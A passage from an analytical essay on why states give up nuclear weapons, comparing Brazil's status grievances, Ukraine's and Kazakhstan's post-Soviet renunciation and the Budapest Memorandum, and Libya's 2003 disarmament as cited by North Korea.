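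The next month Kim Kataguiri, a federal deputy from the small Missão party, proposed a constitutional amendment to allow nuclear weapons. The amendment would also revoke the decrees that brought the NPT and Latin America's regional ban on nuclear weapons into Brazilian law, according to Terra's *O Brasil tem bomba nuclear?* (2026).

Renan Santos, Missão's presidential candidate, said during the 2026 campaign that Brazil would have to discuss having the bomb if it wanted to sit at the table with the United States, India, Russia and China (Gallas 2026, *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?*). He said elsewhere that without it Brazil would remain an "eternal adolescent" in geopolitics (Silva and Kawaguti 2026, *Bomba, urânio e submarino nuclear*). Enéas Carneiro, a nationalist candidate, made a similar argument in 1994 when he called signing non-proliferation treaties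 a humiliation.

None of this amounts to a change of policy. Santos conceded that Brazil could not have nuclear weapons within ten years, and the programme he filed with the electoral court did not mention the bomb directly. He was also the only candidate to propose it explicitly. According to MercoPress' *Flávio Bolsonaro edges Lula in the first round* (2026), Flávio Bolsonaro won about 47 per cent of the first-round vote in October and Lula about 45. That left about 8 per cent for Santos and all the other candidates combined. The historian Carlo Patti told the BBC that Brazil has no nuclear weapons because it doesn't need them.

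### Too little status, or a bargaining position

Brazil may still complain because its status substitutes were too small. It has more than 200 million people and the largest economy in Latin America, so a board seat that alternated with Argentina was unlikely to satisfy it. The Tehran declaration supports this explanation, because it promised Brazil no obvious industrial benefit, and Lula seems to have wanted influence and recognition as well as peace.

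Another explanation is that Brazil uses the language of grievance to protect its industry and its navy. This better fits its refusal to sign the Additional Protocol. Brazil says it will accept stronger safeguards once the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament, which it can hardly expect soon. Meanwhile, it keeps its centrifuges and submarine work away from wider inspection. If Brazil cared mainly about rank, it might have offered to sign in return for a Security Council seat, but it is not known to have done so.

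Each explanation is probably right for a different part of the government. Diplomats have the most to gain from a Council seat, and the navy from keeping its technology private. Ward's work would suggest that a seat might do little to change the navy's position.

The answers to the five questions differ between the roles Brazil holds and the permanent Security Council seat it wants. Like Argentina, Brazil had a place on the IAEA board long before renunciation. The two countries created ABACC themselves, and both roles have lasted. The Council seat has never been available, and any of the five permanent members can block it. In its 2015 account of why it joined the NPT, Brazil cited the end of the Cold War and the stronger review process agreed in 1995, which South Africa had helped to design. It did not mention the hope of an office. The main material benefit to Brazil was keeping its enrichment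 technology and being able to trade more easily with other nuclear suppliers.

Even a permanent seat might not end the complaints. In June 2026 the United States proposed a 25 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, and Lula told ministers that Brazil was too big and had too much history to accept such treatment, as his Workers' Party (PT) reported in *‘Não podemos aceitar tratamento dado pelos EUA ao Brasil’, afirma Lula* (2026). He made much the same argument about the submarine two months later.

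## Ukraine and Kazakhstan after the same inheritance

Ukraine complains that Russia invaded it after promising to respect its borders, whereas Brazil complains mainly about its rank. On 5 December 1994, at a summit in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia gave Ukraine and Kazakhstan security assurances in the same form. Such assurances are political pledges to respect or support a state's security, and are weaker than a treaty duty to defend it.

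Both countries inherited Soviet nuclear weapons and agreed to give them up. Kazakhstan's government now presents this as a national achievement. Ukraine's foreign ministry called the Budapest Memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness" in a 2024 statement that Hoffman quotes in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*.

### Ukraine's claim to own the weapons

Ukraine promised to be non-nuclear before it was independent. In July 1990 its parliament, the Rada, adopted a declaration of sovereignty that ruled out accepting, making or acquiring nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, also finds a political motive. Politicians who wanted independence thought Ukraine could not be fully free while it kept missiles that Moscow controlled.

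That summer Ukraine and Belarus tried to join the NPT while they were still Soviet republics. Ukraine's ambassador to the UN later explained that one aim was "to remind the outer world" that his country existed. Ukraine's renunciation of nuclear weapons was therefore partly a bid for recognition from the start.

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia took over its place in the NPT by sending other governments a diplomatic note. Many Ukrainian politicians thought Ukraine was as much an heir as Russia was. In December 1992 Ukraine's foreign ministry told Western embassies that the breakup had given all four republics with nuclear weapons "undeniable equal rights" to become nuclear-weapon states. The ministry said Ukraine was choosing not to use that right but still owned the components of the warheads on its soil.

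Volodymyr Tolubko, a retired missile general in the Rada, was one of very few Ukrainian politicians or officials who argued for keeping the weapons as a permanent deterrent. President Leonid Kravchuk wanted equal standing with Russia and fair payment. A group of deputies led by Yuri Kostenko wanted to keep some missiles temporarily as a political hedge. In *Interpreting the Bomb*, Sinovets and Budjeryn question the common American assumption that other states value nuclear weapons mainly for deterrence.

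The NPT had no category for a state that owned warheads but did not want to be a nuclear power. The Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 partly recognised such a status. It made Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus successors to the Soviet Union under START, the treaty that cut long-range nuclear arms, and committed them to join the NPT as non-nuclear states. This gave them an equal place in a superpower treaty, on the understanding that they would soon have none of the weapons it covered.

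This did not satisfy the Rada. In November 1993 it ratified START but refused to accept the commitment to join the NPT until Ukraine received compensation and security guarantees.

### What Ukraine received

| Benefit | Details | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic acceptance | American recognition in 1991, then an offer of a partnership charter in 1993 | Status |
| A successor's place in START | Equal party with Russia under the Lisbon Protocol | Status |
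| Compensation for uranium | Reactor fuel from Russia, paid for by the United States | Money, with some status |
| Dismantlement aid | $175 million earmarked in 1992 | Money |
| Easier access to loans | Support from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Money |
| The Budapest Memorandum | Pledges about borders, force and economic pressure | Security |

Ukraine and Russia also argued about what to call the compensation. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had been willing to discuss payment as a gesture of goodwill, while Ukraine wanted it as an owner's right. The fuel would have run the same reactors either way, so this part of the quarrel was about status.

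In January 1994 Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk agreed on the compensation, which covered even the short-range weapons already sent to Russia. According to Budjeryn, they recorded the arrangement in a secret annex. Secret terms could persuade Ukrainian officials that Russia had conceded the point but could do little for Ukraine's reputation abroad.

Joining the NPT also spared Ukraine a loss of status. The foreign ministry warned in February 1993 that other governments would treat a nuclear-armed Ukraine as a violator of the non-proliferation rules. Högklint (2025), in *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance*, adds that staying outside the treaty would have made it much harder to get loans from the IMF and World Bank. Ukraine had hyperinflation at the time and badly needed the loans.

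In Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, Budjeryn calls the result "a fair deal" and says much of it concerned the kind of country Ukraine wanted to become. But other governments accused Ukraine of haggling. A state that asks for something in return may get less credit for its restraint, even when it has good reason to worry about its security, as Ukraine did.

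### What the three powers promised

In the memorandum, the three powers promised to "respect the Independence and Sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine" and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also agreed to ask the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, to act if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. They would consult if questions arose about the commitments.

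Most of this repeated promises that the same governments had already made in the UN Charter and elsewhere. None of it obliged the United States or Britain to defend Ukraine.

The English text deliberately says "assurances", but the Russian and Ukrainian texts use words that mean guarantees. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped negotiate the memorandum, had both delegations state for the record that they understood the term in the weaker English sense. He recalled telling the Ukrainians that "we're not sending the 82nd Airborne", as Averre reports in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin* (2026).

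Ukraine's negotiators therefore knew what they were getting, though citizens who read the text in Ukrainian might reasonably have expected more. When the Rada voted to join the NPT in November 1994, it declared that it would regard force or economic coercion by a nuclear power as a threat to Ukraine's supreme interests. It took the phrase "supreme interests" from the treaty's withdrawal clause, which Ukraine has never invoked.

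Leonid Kuchma, who signed the memorandum as president, told Averre that he had trusted the international order and had not doubted that Yeltsin was friendly. Pifer also says that the negotiators never discussed in detail how Washington would respond to a violation, because they were dealing with Yeltsin. But the danger was already visible. Lawfare points out that the Russian parliament laid claim to a strategic Ukrainian port city in 1993, during the talks.

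### The bargain after two invasions

Ukraine first asked for consultations under the memorandum in March 2014, as Russian troops were seizing Crimea. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, declined to attend the planned meeting in Paris.

Britain and the United States responded with sanctions, training and supplies, and gave much more after the full-scale invasion of 2022. This was more than the memorandum required of them, but Aberystwyth University's *Ukraine peace deal will hinge on security guarantees* (2025) notes that none of it stopped the aggression.

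Ukrainians have largely turned against the bargain. About 30 per cent wanted to keep nuclear weapons in 1994, according to polls that Hoffman cites, while 73 per cent favoured restoring them in December 2024. In another poll that winter, 31 per cent chose nuclear weapons as the best guarantee of security and 29 per cent chose gradual entry into NATO.

President Volodymyr Zelensky said on the memorandum's thirtieth anniversary that it "has not worked for a single day" (Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy* (2024)). That is unfair to its first twenty years, when Ukraine's borders did not change, although a promise to respect borders matters most when another state wants to change them.

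Bill Clinton expressed regret in 2023 for his part in the memorandum. According to NV's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026), he wrote on 5 December 2026 that Ukraine had given up its weapons and had every right to expect the other signatories to honour their commitments. In *Damage Control*, Budjeryn and Umland (2021) argue that the breach also harmed the NPT, because the three powers that gave the assurances are the treaty's depositaries.

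The memory of the Budapest Memorandum affects the current peace talks. Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026 for the first direct talks in nine months (Lippold, *Peace Talks or a New Map of Europe?*, 2026). Washington wants an agreement by January, according to UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026).

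American negotiators have offered guarantees modelled on NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Dunina (2026) reports in *Мир без гарантий или гарантии без мира* that Zelensky also wants foreign troops and that political scientists are warning of a second Budapest Memorandum. Russia rejects any foreign forces in Ukraine and insists that Ukraine stay out of NATO. Kuchma now wants any new agreement to specify who would do what, and in which circumstances.

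Ukraine's foreign ministry says it will accept no "alternatives, surrogates or substitutes" for NATO membership. The ministry means substitutes for security, but a government in this position is unlikely to value a substitute for status much either.

### Whether Ukraine could have kept usable weapons

Pifer thinks Ukraine could not realistically have kept the weapons. Most of the infrastructure for maintaining the warheads was in Russia, replacing it would have cost a huge amount, and Western governments would have been much less friendly. Budjeryn's archival evidence supports him on the technical difficulties. In April 1992 the head of Khartron, a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems, told the country's leaders that without Russia's agreement they could not even add a button to block a launch. Even Tolubko accepted that Ukraine could maintain a nuclear deterrent only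 in close cooperation with Russia, the country that most other Ukrainian politicians feared.

Högklint concludes instead that Ukraine could have turned its inheritance into a weapons programme. Ukraine had designed and built some of the missiles, and its scientists knew how much uranium and plutonium was in each type of warhead. By mid-1993 the guards at the main warhead stores had sworn loyalty to Ukraine. Russia depended on a Ukrainian factory to service many of its missiles, so Ukraine might have traded that work for warhead maintenance.

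Both sides can be right if they mean different periods. Ukraine could not fire the missiles in 1992, but with enough money and time it might have built a small arsenal around the warheads it held. While building it, the country would have been poor and isolated, and Russia would have had a strong reason to attack before Ukraine finished.

People often confuse legal ownership of the weapons with practical control over them. Richard Grenell, an envoy of President Trump, wrote in March 2025 that "the nukes were Russia's", and Nolan (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine*, also denies that Ukraine owned them. Gwara Media's *Debunking Richard Grenell’s manipulation about Ukraine giving away “Russia’s nukes” under Budapest* (2025) disputes Grenell's claim. Ukraine would still have lacked the launch codes even with clear legal title, and engineers did not need title to take a warhead apart.

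A stronger promise might have been a more realistic alternative. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* describes research by a scholar named Bogden, who argues that American officials blocked Ukraine's attempts to trade its arsenal for real guarantees, and even lobbied Europeans to keep the country out of security arrangements outside NATO. Budjeryn is less accusing, but she too finds that by the end of 1992 Ukraine had no prospect of getting more than general assurances from Washington.

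### Kazakhstan as a temporary nuclear state

Kazakhstan's leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, also tried at first to maintain his country's claim to nuclear status. In January 1992, when the French foreign minister asked him in what capacity Kazakhstan would join the NPT, Nazarbayev said it would join as a nuclear state.

His argument relied on the treaty's 1967 cutoff date, since the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan in 1949. Officials in Almaty, then the capital, called their country a "temporary nuclear state". In an internal memorandum, the foreign ministry hoped that this position would give Kazakhstan "powerful leverages over global processes, alongside leading powers", which sounds like a wish for status as well as bargaining power.

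James Baker, the US secretary of state, replied that the NPT allowed no third category. Nazarbayev then asked the United States to promise immediate help if anyone attacked Kazakhstan, but got only the standard assurances it offered all the treaty's non-nuclear members. On his visit to Washington in May 1992, he committed to removing the weapons.

Two other agreements made this easier. Three days before Nazarbayev's visit, Kazakhstan had joined a Russian-led security treaty, and he told critics at home that Russia's nuclear umbrella was the country's best protection. He was also in Washington to sign a deal with Chevron, which planned to invest $50 billion over 40 years in the Tengiz oil field. Oil would have drawn the company to Kazakhstan anyway, but a dispute over warheads could easily have put investors off.

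Kazakhstan also benefited from Ukraine's haggling, without acquiring the same reputation for being difficult. Its parliament waited until December 1993 to approve the NPT, partly to make sure it would get whatever concessions Ukraine obtained.

### A brand built on a test site

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan, 116 of them above ground. Progressive Hub's *A conversation with Togzhan Kassenova about how Kazakhstan became a world leader* describes the high rates of cancer and miscarriage among people living nearby. In 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a protest movement, and on 29 August 1991 Nazarbayev closed the site.

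In *Atomic Steppe*, Kassenova (2022) tells the story through the activists and citizens who campaigned against the tests. Budjeryn gives Nazarbayev more of the credit and notes that the movement was close to his government. The two accounts are compatible if the protesters were mainly responsible for ending the tests and Nazarbayev for deciding what to do about the warheads. He also drew on the protesters' cause. As he faced criticism for giving up the weapons in May 1992, his government released secret papers on the effects of the tests.

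Kazakhstan has since built a series of international roles on this history:

- In 2006 it led the creation of a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Central Asia.
- In 2009 the UN General Assembly adopted its proposal to make 29 August the International Day against Nuclear Tests.
- In February and April 2013 it hosted two rounds of talks in Almaty between Iran and six major powers.
- In 2017 and 2018 it sat on the UN Security Council as an elected member, the first from Central Asia.
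- In March 2025 it chaired a meeting of the ban treaty's members.

Kazakhstan's most substantial role is hosting the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. If a political dispute cuts off a country's supply of reactor fuel, that country can buy from the bank, provided it complies with its safeguards obligations. This gives countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants. In 2009, Kazakhstan offered to host the bank. Other governments and the American investor Warren Buffett gave most of the money, and the uranium arrived in 2019.

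The bank is at the Ulba plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, from which the United States secretly flew out about half a tonne of highly enriched uranium in 1994, with Kazakhstan's agreement. Putting an international reserve at a site that once worried American officials is a sign of trust. The practical effect is harder to see, because commercial suppliers have been reliable enough that the bank had no customers in its first five years.

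Kazakhstan proposed most of these roles itself and then persuaded others to accept them, as Sweden did with its disarmament diplomacy. Nobody had promised it any of them in 1992. The IAEA trusted Kazakhstan with the fuel bank, but the agency's regional groups kept it from standing for the Board until 2025.

### Whether the brand polishes an autocrat's image

Critics say that Kazakhstan's nuclear diplomacy makes an authoritarian government look better than it is. They can point to the 2015 election, which Nazarbayev won with almost 98 per cent of the vote. They can also point to Zhanaozen, where police shot dead more than a dozen people during an oil workers' protest in December 2011. Fourteen months later, diplomats from the major powers arrived in Almaty for talks on Iran's nuclear programme.

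Kazakhstan's disarmament brand also simplifies the history. Speeches about giving up the world's fourth-largest arsenal leave out that Moscow controlled it, and that Nazarbayev first claimed nuclear status and then asked to keep Russian weapons in Kazakhstan. The publisher's description of Kassenova's book calls the country a "global leader in denuclearization". The Astana Times article *Book Telling Story of How Kazakhstan Gave Up Its Nuclear Inheritance Released* repeats the phrase, so an independent scholar's work can also serve the government's message.

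Kazakhstan probably wanted more than a better image, because besides holding conferences and awarding prizes, it gave up weapons-grade uranium and accepted the duties of hosting the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank. Its disarmament policy outlasted Nazarbayev, who resigned in 2019. His successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had earlier headed the UN office in Geneva and served as secretary-general of the Conference on Disarmament. In September 2026 Kazakhstan was still among the states pressing for disarmament at the General Assembly, according to ICAN's *At the UN* (2026).

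Kazakhstan's nuclear record also probably did little to make other governments more tolerant of its repression. Azerbaijan, another authoritarian oil exporter, won a Security Council seat five years before Kazakhstan did, without a comparable disarmament record. Western governments probably overlook abuses in both countries mainly because of their energy and strategic position. Critics are right that Kazakhstan's government uses its disarmament record for publicity, but the record is mostly genuine.

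### Recognition without a test of security

Kazakhstan has been able to enjoy its recognition because Russia hasn't attacked it, and the Budapest assurance has little to do with that. Kazakhstan is Russia's ally, and when unrest broke out in January 2022, Tokayev called in Russian-led troops. About 80 per cent of its oil exports cross Russia by pipeline.

Kazakhstan still has some room to manoeuvre between Russia, China and the United States. In June 2025 it awarded nuclear power projects to both Russia's Rosatom and China's CNNC, and its security ties with the United States are close for a Central Asian country. Its disarmament record helps it talk to all three, but its oil, uranium and location probably matter more.

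The Budapest memorandum plainly failed Ukraine, but it has never been tested in the same way in Kazakhstan. Hoffman therefore goes too far in counting Kazakhstan as one of three failures of the Budapest model on the grounds that the memorandum gives it no protection.

Ukraine's own history is better evidence than a comparison with Kazakhstan, because the two countries are so different. Before 2014, Ukraine was content enough with having given up its weapons that it gave up its highly enriched uranium too. It shipped out all of it, more than 200 kilograms, between 2010 and 2012, and the Obama administration praised it. Russia took Crimea two years after the last shipment. Recognition had satisfied Ukraine reasonably well until then, but it did not help when the country's security was tested.

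Belarus received the same assurance. Its foreign minister told parliament in 1993 that joining the NPT would advance the country's international standing, and its government set no conditions. But Alyaksandr Lukashenka came to power the following year, and since 2023 Belarus has hosted Russian nuclear weapons. His government evidently cared less about that standing than its predecessor did.

| Question | Ukraine | Kazakhstan |
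|---|---|---|
| When was the role available? | Recognition from 1991; compensation and assurances agreed before it joined the NPT | Mostly from 2006, long after renunciation |
| Who could grant or withdraw it? | Chiefly the United States and Russia | The General Assembly, the IAEA and the governments it hosted |
| Did the decision-makers value it? | Yes, especially equality with Russia, but many deputies put security first | Yes, though in 1992 Nazarbayev also wanted investment and protection |
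| What material benefit came with it? | Reactor fuel, dismantlement aid and loans | Dismantlement aid and easier foreign investment |
| How long did it last? | Russia broke its assurance in 2014; other states still recognise Ukraine's borders | Nearly two decades so far |

Ukraine's benefits were mostly inducements it negotiated before joining the NPT. Kazakhstan received some of the same inducements, but it largely built its later standing itself.

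Kassenova thinks giving up the bomb was right despite the invasion of Ukraine (RFE/RL, *Despite Russian Invasion Of Ukraine, Moscow's Neighbors Correct To Give Up The*). Kazakhstan's leaders seem to agree, but they're careful not to provoke Russia and have never officially accused it of breaking the Budapest Memorandum.

In June 2022 Tokayev sat beside Vladimir Putin in St Petersburg and refused to recognise the Russian-backed "quasi-state entities" in eastern Ukraine. Within a day Konstantin Zatulin, a senior member of Russia's parliament, brought up the roughly three million ethnic Russians in Kazakhstan. He said that no territorial questions arise between friends, but that without friendship "everything is possible, as in the case of Ukraine".

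## Libya's readmission and North Korea's use of it as a warning

Libya's case is harder to interpret than Ukraine's. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, and Western governments welcomed him back into diplomacy. In 2011 several of the same governments bombed his forces and helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea has cited his fate ever since as a reason to keep its own weapons.

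Like South Africa, Libya gained readmission. But Britain and the United States offered it to Libya as an inducement, and they could take much of it back.

### Lockerbie and the secret talks

Libya was isolated mainly because of terrorism. On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. Britain and the United States charged two Libyan intelligence agents, and in 1992 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, adding to those the United States already had in place.

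In August 1998 the two governments separated the disputes. The UN would suspend its sanctions if Libya handed over the suspects for trial in the Netherlands, but the American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons programmes. Libya handed the men over in April 1999, after UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and Nelson Mandela passed on assurances that the trial would not be used to undermine the regime. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the victims' families $2.7 billion.

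Libya's weapons programmes took longer to resolve. Jentleson and Whytock (2005) report in *Who "Won" Libya?* that Libya offered to end them at its first secret meeting with the Americans, in May 1999. The Clinton administration wanted to settle Lockerbie first. Meanwhile, Libya kept buying nuclear equipment, and around the end of 2001 it paid A. Q. Khan's smuggling network at least $100 million for a complete enrichment plant.

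Early in 2003 Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam approached British intelligence, and talks on the weapons began that March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. In Pauly's account (*They Will Laugh at Us*, 2025), the Libyans admitted very little for six months. In October American and British intelligence intercepted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, at the Italian port of Taranto and found five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The agencies told the Libyans privately, and within two weeks Libya let in a team of experts. In November the CIA gave the Libyans a recording of Khan discussing the purchase with the head of their nuclear programme. In December the Libyans handed over designs for a warhead, and on 19 December Libya announced that it was giving everything up.

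### What persuaded Gaddafi

The Bush administration credited the Iraq war with Libya's decision to disarm. During the 2004 election campaign, Vice President Dick Cheney often said that Libya announced the decision five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein.

But Libya had opened the talks before the invasion. Jentleson and Whytock think the threat of force mattered but was probably not the most important factor. They give more weight to sanctions, which had deprived the oil industry of investment, and to Gaddafi's troubles with Islamists and army officers at home. They also stress that the United States had stopped demanding a change of government and would accept a change of policy.

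Pauly argues that fear alone made Gaddafi keep the programme. He ordered the enrichment plant after the attacks of September 2001, when American threats had become more believable. After Saddam's capture he tried to postpone the announcement, worried that admitting to the weapons would give the Americans a reason to attack. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, persuaded him to go ahead in a half-hour phone call. In Pauly's account, the seized shipment helped partly because Britain and the United States kept it quiet when they could have used it to argue for another war. Saif al-Islam later said that their discretion had convinced his father they were sincere.

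Witnesses on both sides had a stake in their accounts, since Libyan officials did not want to look frightened and Bush's officials wanted the Iraq war to have achieved something. The order of events supports the scholars' explanation over Cheney's. Sanctions best explain why Libya wanted a deal, and the ship explains why it stopped denying its nuclear programme when it did. The war may have sped up the process.

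### Seven years of recognition

On the day of the announcement, Blair said that Libya's actions entitled it to rejoin the international community. President Bush said that weapons of mass destruction "do not bring influence or prestige", which comes close to the argument for a status substitute. Libya then received a good deal of recognition.

| Date | Recognition | Who granted it |
|---|---|---|
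| March 2004 | Blair visits Gaddafi | Britain |
| April and September 2004 | Most American sanctions end | United States |
| May 2006 | Full diplomatic relations | United States |
| June 2006 | Removal from the list of state sponsors of terrorism | United States |
| October 2007 | Election to the Security Council for 2008–2009 | UN General Assembly |
| December 2007 | Gaddafi visits Paris | France |
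| September 2008 | Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, visits Tripoli | United States |
| September 2009 | Ali Treki, a Libyan diplomat, begins a year as president of the General Assembly | UN General Assembly |

The UN offices were only partly a reward for disarming. Regional groups rotate them among their members, and Libya had chaired the UN's human rights commission in 2003, months before it gave anything up. However, the United States had opposed Libya's earlier attempts to join the Security Council and did not oppose its 2007 bid.

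Libyan officials were unhappy well before 2011. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed some of them in 2005 and 2006, and writes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that they felt cheated and humiliated. The economic revival they expected had not come, and they thought other governments still treated them as second-class participants in international meetings. Ludovica Castelli writes in the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* that by late 2004 they were waiting for arms sales and security assurances, and that Libya had trouble getting help with civil nuclear power.

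The Libyans also minded how others told the story. Gaddafi had told Blair that he did not want to seem to have given in to Washington, and Libya's announcement said it had acted of its own free will. American politicians then described him as scared by Saddam's fate. A leader who disarms partly to gain standing loses some of it if the other side boasts of having forced him. Bush and Blair could easily have corrected this, but Bush was campaigning for re-election on the Iraq war.

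### The intervention of 2011

Protests against Gaddafi began in Benghazi in February 2011, and his forces fired on them. *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016) gives a death toll of at least 1,000 by the eve of the intervention. On 17 March, with Gaddafi's troops approaching Benghazi, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. South Africa voted for the resolution, while Brazil was one of five members that abstained. Air strikes began two days later. Rebels killed Gaddafi on 20 October.

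Libya had already lost most of its recognition by the time the bombing started. The Arab League suspended it on 22 February. On 1 March the UN General Assembly suspended it from the Human Rights Council, less than ten months after electing it. On 10 March France, which had received Gaddafi in Paris, became the first country to recognise the rebels' council.

Whether the intervention also broke the 2003 bargain depends on the bargain's terms. The Libyans had asked for a security guarantee and did not get one. American negotiators had said repeatedly that they did not seek to overthrow the regime, and Blair had promised a positive response. In June 2006 Britain went further and signed a joint letter with Libya in which each country promised not to use force against the other. According to Nguyen's *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances*, Britain also promised to seek Security Council action if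 anyone attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons. An American official said it would be premature for the United States to make a similar promise.

Pauly concludes that Britain broke a written commitment in 2011 and that the United States went back on an assurance. Those who decided on the war seem hardly to have noticed this. Memoirs of the White House meetings suggest that none of Obama's senior advisers brought up the 2003 deal. A few younger staff members worried that attacking Libya might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the conversation moved on to other subjects.

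Defenders of the intervention reply that Gaddafi had traded his weapons programmes for better relations, that nobody had promised he could stay in power whatever he did, and that Western governments acted in 2011 because he was threatening a city. The British letter used the language of the UN Charter, which allows force when the Security Council authorises it. Brookings' *Everyone says the Libya intervention was a failure. They’re wrong* points out that the civil war had already begun and that the resolution's purpose was to protect civilians.

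This answers the legal charge well, but it is weaker on what happened after Benghazi was safe. In April Obama, Sarkozy and the British prime minister, David Cameron, wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power, and the bombing went on for six more months. The Strauss Center's *Did the Military Intervention in Libya Succeed?* summarises Alan Kuperman's argument that without the intervention the war would have ended in about six weeks, with fewer civilians dead. The legal answer is also little comfort to another dictator deciding whether to disarm, who wants to know whether the same governments might turn on him later and may not care much how good their reasons would be.

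Saif al-Islam told Braut-Hegghammer that one of his father's hardest worries in 2003 was that Western powers might one day support an uprising against him if he gave up the programme. Gaddafi therefore knew of the risk when he gave it up.

Keeping the programme probably would not have saved Gaddafi. Saif al-Islam and the programme's head both said that Libya would have had a weapon in 2008, five years after it gave up the programme, but Braut-Hegghammer calls this clearly unrealistic and thinks the programme was unlikely ever to succeed. Libya still had several tonnes of mustard agent awaiting destruction in 2011, which did not deter the intervention.

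Readmission therefore does fairly badly on the five questions. It was on offer before Libya decided, and its most valuable parts came from the United States and Britain, which could withdraw them. Libyan officials plainly valued it, though Gaddafi seems to have cared more about staying in power. The main material benefit was the end of sanctions, which brought less investment than officials had hoped. The recognition lasted a little over seven years.

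### What North Korea says about Libya

For a few years Western officials recommended Libya as an example. *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) called it a model for ending a weapons programme by changing a regime's behaviour without removing the regime. On 10 October 2006, the day after North Korea's first nuclear test, the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, told parliament that Libya was an example for North Korea, as the MP Julian Lewis records in *Foreign Affairs* (2006).

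On 22 March 2011, three days after the air strikes began, a North Korean foreign ministry official called Libya's 2003 deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", according to a news report quoted in National Review (2011). After North Korea's third nuclear test, in February 2013, the state news agency KCNA wrote of the "tragic consequences" for countries that had given up their nuclear programmes halfway. In 2016 it named Saddam and Gaddafi as examples.

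The argument reached a crisis in 2018, as President Trump prepared to meet Kim Jong Un. John Bolton, the national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model", meaning the quick and complete removal of North Korea's nuclear programme. In 2003 British and American officials had kept Bolton out of the Libyan talks because they feared he would wreck them.

Kim Kye Gwan, a vice foreign minister, replied on 16 May that North Korea was "neither Libya nor Iraq", as BloombergQuint's *Bolton Emerges as Potential Spoiler for Trump's Kim Summit* reports. In the full statement, published by the Korea Policy Institute (2018), he objected to disarming first and receiving compensation afterwards. He also called it absurd to compare a nuclear weapon state with Libya, which had barely started its nuclear development. This second objection is about North Korea's rank as well as its safety.

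Trump's attempt to help made things worse. He said the Libya model was not what he had in mind, but Arms Control Today's *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning* notes that he had confused the 2003 agreement with the 2011 war. "We decimated that country," he said, warning that the same could happen to North Korea without a deal. Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning on 21 May. Choe Son Hui, another vice foreign minister, answered that North Korea had paid a heavy price to build up its strength so that it would not follow Libya. Trump cancelled the meeting the day she answered, then changed his mind, and he met Kim Jong Un in Singapore on 12 June.

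North Korea's more recent official language leaves less room for any bargain. In June 2026, more than three months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, its foreign ministry called denuclearisation an "irreversibly finalised" matter. The ministry was responding to American meetings with South Korea and Japan, according to the North Korea Times' *N Korea calls denuclearisation an "irreversibly finalised" matter*. The connection with Iran comes from outside analysts. Park Chan-kyong (2026), in *North Korea plays US-China rivalry card to justify ‘irreversible’ nuclear status*, reports their view that Pyongyang wanted Russian and Chinese support before Washington turned its attention back to Korea. Kim had already used the word "irreversible" about a 2022 law on the country's nuclear status.

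### A cause or an excuse

Libya's experience can't explain why North Korea built the bomb. Park and Kidron (2026), in *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, recall that inspectors found signs of secret plutonium production in 1992 and that the United States planned to bomb the Yongbyon nuclear site in 1994. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003, eleven months before Libya's announcement. Libya's readmission was going fairly well when North Korea tested its first device. Washington had restored full relations with Libya five months earlier. In announcing the test, North Korea complained of American efforts to isolate and stifle it (quoted in Prosser).

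Park and Kidron think North Korea succeeded because South Korea would not risk a war to stop it, whereas Israel used force against Iraq, Syria and Iran. In 1994 the South Korean president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with Bill Clinton not to strike. Their argument better explains why North Korea could build the weapons than why it wanted them, but it too does not depend on Libya.

Libya could still have influenced North Korea's later nuclear policy. Kim Jong Un took power in December 2011, two months after Gaddafi's death, and has carried out four of North Korea's six nuclear tests. The Soufan Center suggested in 2018 that the Libyan example had driven Kim to seek a working deterrent. But North Korea had already tested twice and revealed a new enrichment plant before the Libyan uprising. Kim was also still willing to negotiate after Gaddafi's death. In February 2012 North Korea agreed to suspend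 nuclear tests in return for American food aid, though the deal collapsed within weeks over a rocket launch. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi in 2011 for handing over his equipment, yet Iran accepted strict limits on its own nuclear programme four years later.

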